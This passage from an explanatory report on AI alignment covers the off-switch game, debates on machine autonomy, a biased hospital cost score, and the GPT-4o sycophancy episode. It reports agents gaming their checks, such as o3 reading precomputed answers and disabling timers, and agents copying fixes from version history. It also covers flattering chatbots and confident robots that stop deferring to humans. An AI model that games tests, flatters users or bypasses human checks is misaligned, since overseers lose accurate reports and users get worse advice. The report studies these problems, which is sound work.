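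The argument does lack this step, but developers often supply it, since reinforcement learning trains systems to earn as much reward as possible. Bruiger also accepts that the chess computer Deep Blue could cause a catastrophe if people gave it unlimited resources and ordered it to improve its chess by taking over the internet, but calls this an insane human decision. Like Wiener, Bruiger therefore places the fault in the purpose people give the machine, and a machine without a will could still carry out that purpose.

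### The off-switch game

If a fixed objective gives a machine a reason to disable its off switch, perhaps the machine should be less certain of its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) models this idea with a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a human, who either allows the action or switches the robot off. Its objective is to do what the human wants, but it is uncertain how much the human would like the action.

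Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who makes no mistakes, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. So the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone and letting the human decide.

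Real people make mistakes, so let e be the rate at which the human makes the wrong choice, either by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. The good case now contributes 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e), and the bad case contributes −0.4 × 20 × e, so deferring is worth 6 − 14e. This is positive as long as the human errs less than about 43% of the time.

If the robot is 90% confident that the action is good, acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the human's error rate. The robot therefore stops deferring once the human errs more than about 18% of the time. At 99% confidence, the threshold falls to about 2%.

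| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Error rate at which it stops deferring | What it does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | about 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | about 18% | Acts |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | about 2% | Acts |

The robot defers because the human's decision gives it information about its goal. That information is worth less as the robot becomes more confident. In the last column, the unsure robot stops when it gives up on human judgement, but a confident one goes ahead without permission.

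Capability can make a robot less likely to defer to a human, because a system that predicts human wishes better will usually be more confident about them. This is a problem only if the confidence is unjustified. Suppose a good action is worth 10 to the human, a bad one −20, and no action 0. The robot is 90% confident that its action is good, but such actions are good only 60% of the time. The human, if asked, misjudges good and bad actions alike 20% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 7 and deferring 6.8, so it acts. On average, however, acting is actually worth −2 and deferring 3.2. Although the robot was trying to help, its overconfidence left the human 5.2 worse off on average than deferring would have.

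A more capable system might also change the human's error rate. It could explain its plans so clearly that people judged them better, which would give it more reason to defer, or its plans could become so complicated that people judged them worse. We can't tell from the game which is more likely.

The game also assumes that the robot cares about the human's payoff. The paperclip maximiser cares only about paperclips and is certain of that goal, so it learns nothing about what it should want when a human reaches for the switch, and deferring could only lead to fewer paperclips.

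### Would a machine that chose its own ends be safer?

Some philosophers think the trouble with the paperclip maximiser is too little autonomy. It finds ingenious ways to make paperclips but never evaluates whether they are worth making. On this view, a machine that could reflect on its goals might recognise that they were foolish and give them up.

*Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) develops this objection against Russell. Wright and Sparks agree with him that a machine should be uncertain about human objectives, but they point out that people sometimes want bad things, and a machine that learned our wishes perfectly would help with those too. They want machines to respond to good reasons for adopting an end, and they deny that a machine that efficiently pursues pointless ends is really intelligent. They don't ask for autonomy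 in Kant's full sense, which they think machines may never be capable of.

Hooker and Kim, in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2019), rely on a Kantian idea of autonomy. An autonomous agent acts for reasons, and those reasons must be consistent with the assumption that everyone who has them acts the same way. Breaking a promise for convenience fails this test because it relies on trust that would vanish if everyone broke promises for convenience. Hooker and Kim argue that autonomy also requires respecting the autonomy of other agents, so a truly autonomous machine would be ethical.

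Hooker and Kim's conclusion depends heavily on how they define autonomy. If only ethical machines count as truly autonomous, the paperclip maximiser isn't truly autonomous, but it is just as dangerous. Bostrom anticipated this kind of objection. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them, a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Hooker and Kim's argument is therefore a reason to try to build truly autonomous machines in this sense, but it doesn't show that machines will become ethical as they become more capable or less supervised.

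Müller and Cannon argue in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021) that Bostrom's case uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will outstrip us and escape our control is about general intelligence, the broad kind people have, which includes the ability to think about one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving given goals. If the word changes meaning between premises, the argument is invalid.

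The demand for clarity is fair, but the argument can probably be restated using only instrumental intelligence. Planning, persuasion, engineering and breaking into computers are all skills for achieving given goals, and a machine far better than people at all of them could be very hard to stop. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do great damage if badly designed or used. A machine might also think about its goals and still keep them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that an agent judges a proposed change of goal by the goals it has now. A paperclip maximiser would therefore judge whether to become kind by how many paperclips it would make as a result.

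Totschnig argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow, by contrast, found goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Even Bostrom allowed exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

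These arguments weaken the claim that a machine would pursue paperclips forever. But a machine that can change its goal might not adopt one that people share. It might switch from paperclips to staples, or to a goal that no human could understand. People have reasoned for thousands of years about which goals are worth pursuing and still disagree, although they have similar brains and bodies and depend on one another. A machine that has none of this in common with us might reason just as carefully and settle on values that disregard human interests.

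Reasoning about ends could also weaken the machine's incentive to leave the off switch alone. In the game, the robot defers because the human's wishes determine which actions are good. Suppose the robot instead judges actions by its own view of what is good, as Wright and Sparks would like. It is 90% confident that an action is good, and it believes that people are wrong about such questions 20% of the time. The calculation is the same as before, so it acts without asking. If its moral judgement is better than ours, this could prevent a serious wrong, but if its judgement is worse, we have lost the chance to correct it. Before giving a machine this autonomy, we would need a way to check its moral judgement, including on questions where people disagree.

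## A hospital risk score and a flattering chatbot

Two systems in real use, both much simpler than the hypothetical paperclip maximiser, went wrong because of what their developers trained them to do. One scored patients for a healthcare programme, and the other answered questions in a chat window. Both mostly gave advice, which people could ignore, and their developers corrected them by changing the training without changing their freedom to act. The two cases are therefore good tests of goal misspecification.

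### A score that predicted cost

Many US health systems give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places in these programmes are limited, so they use software to find the patients who would benefit most. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined one widely used product. Unusually for outside researchers, they could see its inputs, its outputs and the quantity it was built to predict.

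The software took in a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. From these it predicted the cost of each patient's care the following year, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of medical need. According to *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a summary of several studies by the business school Chicago Booth, the software automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on the doctor's input.

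Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 26% more chronic illnesses, and across the range of scores they had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The gap arose because the score used cost as a proxy for illness, and Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a later reanalysis, attributes the difference in cost to unequal access to care, which makes white patients more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities.

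The software was good at predicting cost. At the median score, Black and white patients went on to have similar costs, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively. A more capable model with the same target wouldn't have helped, since even a perfect forecast of spending would give a low score to a very sick person who receives little care.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. First, they simulated a programme with no gap in health by replacing the healthiest white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the line rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better-designed score would probably not reach this often-quoted figure. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a score has to predict, and it brought in only Black patients from below the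 line, although some white patients there must have been sick too.

The second estimate is closer to what a developer could do. The team trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
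|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the third. The third model also captured more of the illness and less of the spending, as we would expect given its target.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. This excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, when the researchers and the manufacturer replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. They kept the rest of the system the same, so the case isolates the effect of the objective more cleanly than most real cases do.

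### An update that rewarded approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

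OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, among other things. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

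The pre-launch tests missed the problem for much the same reason. OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the new model also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers and launched. Those numbers came partly from the same kind of approval that the update rewarded, so they were poorly suited to showing that approval had become the wrong thing to reward.

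By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The evidence about the cause is weaker for the chatbot than in the hospital case. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI initially thought each change may have contributed. Better memory is closer to a new capability than to a new objective. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy was due to the thumbs signal alone.

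### What flattering chatbots do to people

The episode raised the question of whether flattery does any harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The paper's 2025 preprint includes a test on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models told them on average 51% of the time that they hadn't.

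In one of the experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and they were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, they rated its responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Training chatbots on such ratings will tend to make them more flattering.

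However, this experiment compared the flattering chatbot with an openly critical one. It shows that flattery and criticism have different effects, but it doesn't show that people would have behaved better with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 participants choices from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some participants then talked to an ordinary AI model, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some to nobody.

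The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this effect but didn't leave people further apart than if they had no advice. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would drive choices apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, allow for it and still learn from the information that comes with it.

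These results are compatible, because flattery can make advice worse while still leaving it better than none. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems, found that a less sycophantic chatbot turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a more sycophantic one. The tasks also differ, since people have more reason to want reassurance about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment. Rewarding approval may therefore mostly make chatbots less helpful in everyday decisions, but do more serious harm in personal conflicts or among vulnerable people.

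Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some agreement but not too much, which would limit how far competition for users pushes developers toward sycophancy.

### Does scale create the fault or multiply it?

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI withdrew the update, and Conlon and Schwardmann report that the number had reached 1 billion by 2026. The danger of the flattery came largely from this scale of deployment. Suppose that each week the flattery leads one user in 100,000 to make a decision they badly regret. A trial with 10,000 users would probably reveal no such case, but among 500 million users there would be about 5,000 a week.

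But the model OpenAI released to everybody was the same one that some testers had thought slightly off. In the hospital case, too, the gap appeared both in the researchers' sample and in the manufacturer's much larger national data. Wider deployment spread the effects of faults the systems already had. If the systems had had the right objectives, it would have spread good advice instead.

There are two partial exceptions. The first is that a larger audience is more varied. OpenAI pointed out that a single default personality can't suit 500 million people across every culture. Some users want blunt criticism and others want encouragement, so a chatbot that suits its first thousand users perfectly may depart from what later users want, even if it doesn't change. Scale then helps cause the departure, although we could also describe the problem as one objective failing to represent many people's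 wishes.

Scale also supplies the feedback. OpenAI could train on thumbs-up data only because many people pressed the button. A smaller company's users would presumably have liked agreement just as much, though, so scale made the feedback available but was not what made it misleading.

Scale can also help expose a fault. OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of the full release, after its own tests had missed it. The cost model was also used on large numbers of patients, but nobody noticed the gap, because patients it overlooks have no obvious way to find out. The fault wasn't confined to one popular product. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated 10 widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Ten smaller companies using the same standard could have done as much damage as one large one.

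### Why objectives leave things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the economics of contracts to argue that carefulness has limits, so a more careful team than these developers might also have written the wrong objective. An employer who wants a worker to do the right thing in every situation would ideally write a complete contract, which specifies the reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write such a contract, because people can't think of every situation, drafting takes time, and a court can't enforce terms about things nobody can observe or verify.

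Designers of AI systems have the same trouble with reward functions. They overlook circumstances, save effort, and don't know how to turn some values into a signal a machine can learn from. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a misspecified reward is "not an accident; it is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models. A complete contract for a chatbot would need to specify the right reward for every possible response to every possible prompt.

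Employers need contracts partly because workers usually have interests of their own. An AI system gets its objective from people, as Samuel and Wiener assumed. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the system can still conflict with its user, because people can't specify that objective completely and correctly. This argument fits both our cases, where the objective came entirely from the developers.

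The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom added a result about jobs in which only some tasks are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though it can measure the scores accurately. By the same reasoning, OpenAI might have done better to give ChatGPT's thumbs signal less weight, or none, because users had no button for rating candour. Health systems were in a similar position, since insurance claims record spending precisely but medical need only indirectly.

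People cope with incomplete contracts by filling in the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid to carry boxes across a room when a vase appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing they would be blamed or charged for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can draw on the norms and institutions people use to interpret their agreements.

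Language models have since become much better at this kind of interpretation. GPT-4o gave Thorstad a sensible answer about curing cancer, and OpenAI's written guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The April version of GPT-4o flattered people anyway, because its training rewarded flattery, and that outweighed both its ability to interpret unwritten terms and the written rule.

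### What an omission costs

An incomplete objective does harm only under certain conditions, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another, but it keeps improving the attributes it was told about.

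They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute will have fallen to its lowest possible value. This may not matter if the lowest value is tolerable. But under two conditions, a robot pursuing any fixed objective that omits an attribute will eventually leave the person worse off than any level we choose. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to be disastrous. The result doesn't depend on how the robot optimises or on which attributes the person leaves out.

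Suppose, for example, that a chatbot divides 10 units of effort between being pleasant, a, and being candid, b, so that a + b = 10. The true value of its answers to the user is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of either quality therefore adds less value than the one before, and answers with almost none of one quality are terrible. The proxy counts only a, the effort spent on being pleasant.

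| Pleasantness (a) | Candour (b) | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

The proxy omits candour in every row, but the damage appears only in the later ones. A chatbot that starts too blunt, at (1, 9), improves as training pushes it towards pleasantness. A developer who stopped at (5, 5) would think the proxy had worked perfectly. With further training, the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls. The last step raises the proxy by less than one unit and lowers the true value by 4.5 units. So the omission causes the fault, and the strength of the optimisation determines how much damage it does. If the objective included both pleasantness and candour, stronger optimisation would bring the chatbot closer to (5, 5) and keep it there.

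The two conditions also matter. If some rule kept candour from falling below 1, the true value could not drop below 2.20 from this starting point. If the true value were simply a + b, it would be 10 in every row and the omission would do no harm, because each unit of pleasantness would make up for a lost unit of candour.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave unmentioned attributes as they are, though it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. Or the person could update the proxy as circumstances change, which works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react. In the example, someone who checks after every unit of change can stop the chatbot at (5, 5), but someone who waits for eight units will find it at (9, 1), no better than when it started. Operational autonomy, here the amount of optimisation that happens between checks,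 therefore affects the outcome.

The theorem describes an idealised optimiser with a fixed objective, so experiments are needed to find out how far real systems go and whether more capable models go further. The hospital software only made predictions, and the health system did the optimising when it chose the patients with the highest scores.

### Are these failures of alignment?

Some readers will think these cases belong to other fields. A statistician might call the hospital score a measurement error, and a lawyer might call it discrimination. Neither description requires a machine with misaligned goals, and a formula that predicts spending has no goals in the ordinary sense.

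Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that problems of fairness and bias "are fundamentally alignment problems", because in each, a system follows an objective that differs from what people value. This report's broad definition of value alignment leads to the same conclusion. Calling the hospital case a measurement error also makes it sound easier to catch than it was. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the cost model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost was reliable and well measured. To find the fault, someone had to ask whether cost was an acceptable stand-in for need when access to care was unequal, which is partly a question about values.

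Alignment also depends on whose values we mean. These care programmes were meant partly to save money, so a score that predicted cost served one of the health systems' aims while failing many patients. Similarly, in the online discussions examined in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users were seriously concerned that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts, while others welcomed its support and some treated it as a source of therapy. A chatbot that flatters someone who wants flattery is aligned with that person's immediate wishes, but perhaps not with their interests or those of a friend they have quarrelled with.

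Under a narrower definition, only agents that pursue goals can be misaligned, so the hospital score doesn't count. Goal misspecification then loses its clearest real example, and autonomy looks more important only because the definition excludes systems that have little of it. GPT-4o would be a borderline case, since OpenAI trained it towards a reward but it only talked to users.

### Would human review have prevented the harm?

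The hospital software had some autonomy because it automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile, and a defender of the autonomy explanation can point to this. But the automatic selection had limited effect, since most of the selected patients never joined the programme. Only 1.3% of the sample enrolled, while 3% scored above the line.

Obermeyer and colleagues' data also show roughly how much human judgement helped. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. Doctors' decisions, along with administrative factors such as where patients received care, therefore achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement. Requiring a doctor to approve every automatic selection would probably have done little more,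 because the patients who lost out were mostly those whose scores were too low, and the software never prompted doctors to consider anybody below the 55th percentile.

ChatGPT had more autonomy in one respect, since nobody at OpenAI read each reply before it went out. But the user read it and could reject the advice before acting on it, so in that sense a human reviewed every decision. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Users were poorly placed to notice the flattery, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on their approval.

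## Reward hacking as models become more capable

The developers of the hospital score and the chatbot noticed that their objectives were bad and changed them. Suppose instead that nobody notices, and the next system is more capable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that an ideal optimiser with an incomplete objective would eventually do serious damage. Experiments since 2022 have tested whether real systems get worse in this way as they improve, and the answer depends a good deal on what "improve" means.

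### Nine flawed objectives in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately wrote flawed objectives and used reinforcement learning to train agents of different strengths on them. The agents acted in four simulated environments: motorway traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Each environment had a true reward, representing what people wanted, and at least one proxy reward, with nine proxies in total. The researchers trained each agent only on a proxy, then scored it on both the proxy and the true reward.

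Pan and colleagues varied capability mainly by enlarging the agent's neural network by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and better information about the environment. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, it fell suddenly because the agent switched strategies at a certain network size.

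The clearest example comes from the traffic simulation, where the true aim was short journeys and the proxy was high average speed. Small networks let a self-driving car merge from the slip road, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road, which raised the average speed. Suppose, for example, that 20 cars use a one-kilometre stretch. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it waits for ten minutes first, the other 19 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. During the wait, the average speed is almost 24 metres per second instead of 20, but the average journey time rises from 50 seconds to 70.

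A developer would have had little warning that the agents would exploit the proxy reward. In most of the environments, the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated even where the agents exploited the proxy, and the correlation was higher early in training than at the end. Pan and colleagues also tried several automatic detectors for misbehaving agents, and each did poorly on at least one task.

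Two of the five failures are more debatable. The larger COVID agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It lost true reward only because Pan and colleagues counted the political cost of restricting people before an outbreak was visible. The larger insulin agent reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and many doctors would prefer its treatment even though it used more insulin. It did worse on the true reward because that measured the cost to a patient with little money. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for about every 4,200 units.

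In Riverraid, by contrast, larger networks scored higher on both a proxy reward and the true reward. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. A flawed proxy can therefore stay harmless as capability grows if the best way to satisfy it happens to be something people want.

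### How far can a proxy be pushed?

Chatbot developers often use a reward model as their proxy, which is a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far they could optimise against a reward model before the answers got worse. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels.

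One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling. The chatbot writes n answers to a question and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen, so a larger n means more optimisation. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 and a d of about 2.4.

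They found that the gold score, the experiment's version of true reward, followed a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is how quickly the answers improve at first, and β is how quickly the proxy starts to mislead. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1. True reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It is back to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the chosen answers are no better than the starting model's. The proxy score, meanwhile, has kept rising. (These numbers are for illustration. The experiment stopped at the best of 60,000 answers, where d is about 3.2, and reaching 5 would take the best of about 200 billion.)

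In general, the peak comes at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the distance a developer can safely go and the benefit at that distance. Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so a more capable reward model protects against overoptimisation. Replacing the reward model during training also helps. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a slightly different curve, R(d) = d(α − β log d), and calculated the effect of splitting training into k rounds with a new reward model for each. Under their simplifying assumptions, two rounds double both the safe distance and the height of the peak.

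They also varied the size of the chatbot itself, comparing models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The results fit poorly with the view that larger models exploit proxies more. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same d for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which shows how far a model has exploited the proxy, was also nearly the same.

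This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' findings, because Gao and colleagues compared models after the same amount of optimisation, whereas Pan and colleagues used size as a way of increasing it. A larger model may exploit a proxy more because it searches harder or for longer, and an experiment that holds the search fixed will not show this. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues warned that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for models that were.

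*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted a curve to overoptimization in reinforcement learning. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the curve also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. A more capable model may therefore be less easily misled, at least by crude proxies like length.

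### Models that can tell they are cheating

The agents in the traffic simulation did not understand the purpose of a journey, but by 2025 a lack of understanding no longer explained reward hacking by language models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes tests of o3, then a new model from OpenAI. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned it. It also disabled the timing mechanism, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

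METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR ran one task 20 times with each of five prompts. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

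| Instruction added to the task | Share of runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, which could easily be chance. METR also notes that o3 may have recognised the Alzheimer's story as contrived.

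o3 cheated unusually often on this task. Across HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where the model could usually see the whole scoring program. METR suggests that this made the program easier to get round and may have prompted the model to try, though RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. People who had attempted the same tasks were paid for high scores, but METR knew of only one case of a person cheating in a similar way.

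A year later, METR (2026) found a higher rate of detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the model's capability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

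### Rates that rose and then fell

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison across model generations. Researchers at Scale AI examined 3,810 successful attempts at programming and other agent tasks. Language models judged each attempt, recording a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately bypassed the task and had affected, or meant to affect, its grade. To check these judgments, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automated verdict matched theirs on all 31.

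The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software. The table gives the share of passed tasks with a violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Next model compared | Latest model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Most of the violations involved a project's version history, which sometimes contained the official fix that an agent could find and copy. Among the tasks that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, there were 70 on which only GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and 1 on which only GPT-5.1 did. GPT-5.1 had the same opportunity to cheat but hardly ever used it.

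Cheating rates fell in the latest models, whereas they should have been highest there if capability alone determined them. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because the test settings differed and the latest models may have had less access to version histories or the internet. However, the fall isn't fully explained by which tasks the models passed. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4.

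Leading models also did better in a newer comparison. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which tested agents on 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. This comparison can't separate the effect of capability from differences in how the companies train their models, but it shows that a very capable model can have a low measured rate.

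In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models did better on a different measure. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel, along with tests of each separate feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the weaker models failed more of the hidden ones. Even the strongest models scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, and the gap was larger on bigger projects. For every tenfold increase in the amount of code, the gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points.

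Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, and some of it clearly was. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But a weak model that tries to build a database without cheating, and can't make the parts work together, will have the same sort of gap. SpecBench is therefore better evidence that stronger models write better software than that they are less inclined to cheat.

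### Do errors become systematic or erratic?

A capable system with a flawed objective is most worrying if it pursues the wrong thing consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' mistakes are by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the erratic part. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 3² = 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all of its error is variance.

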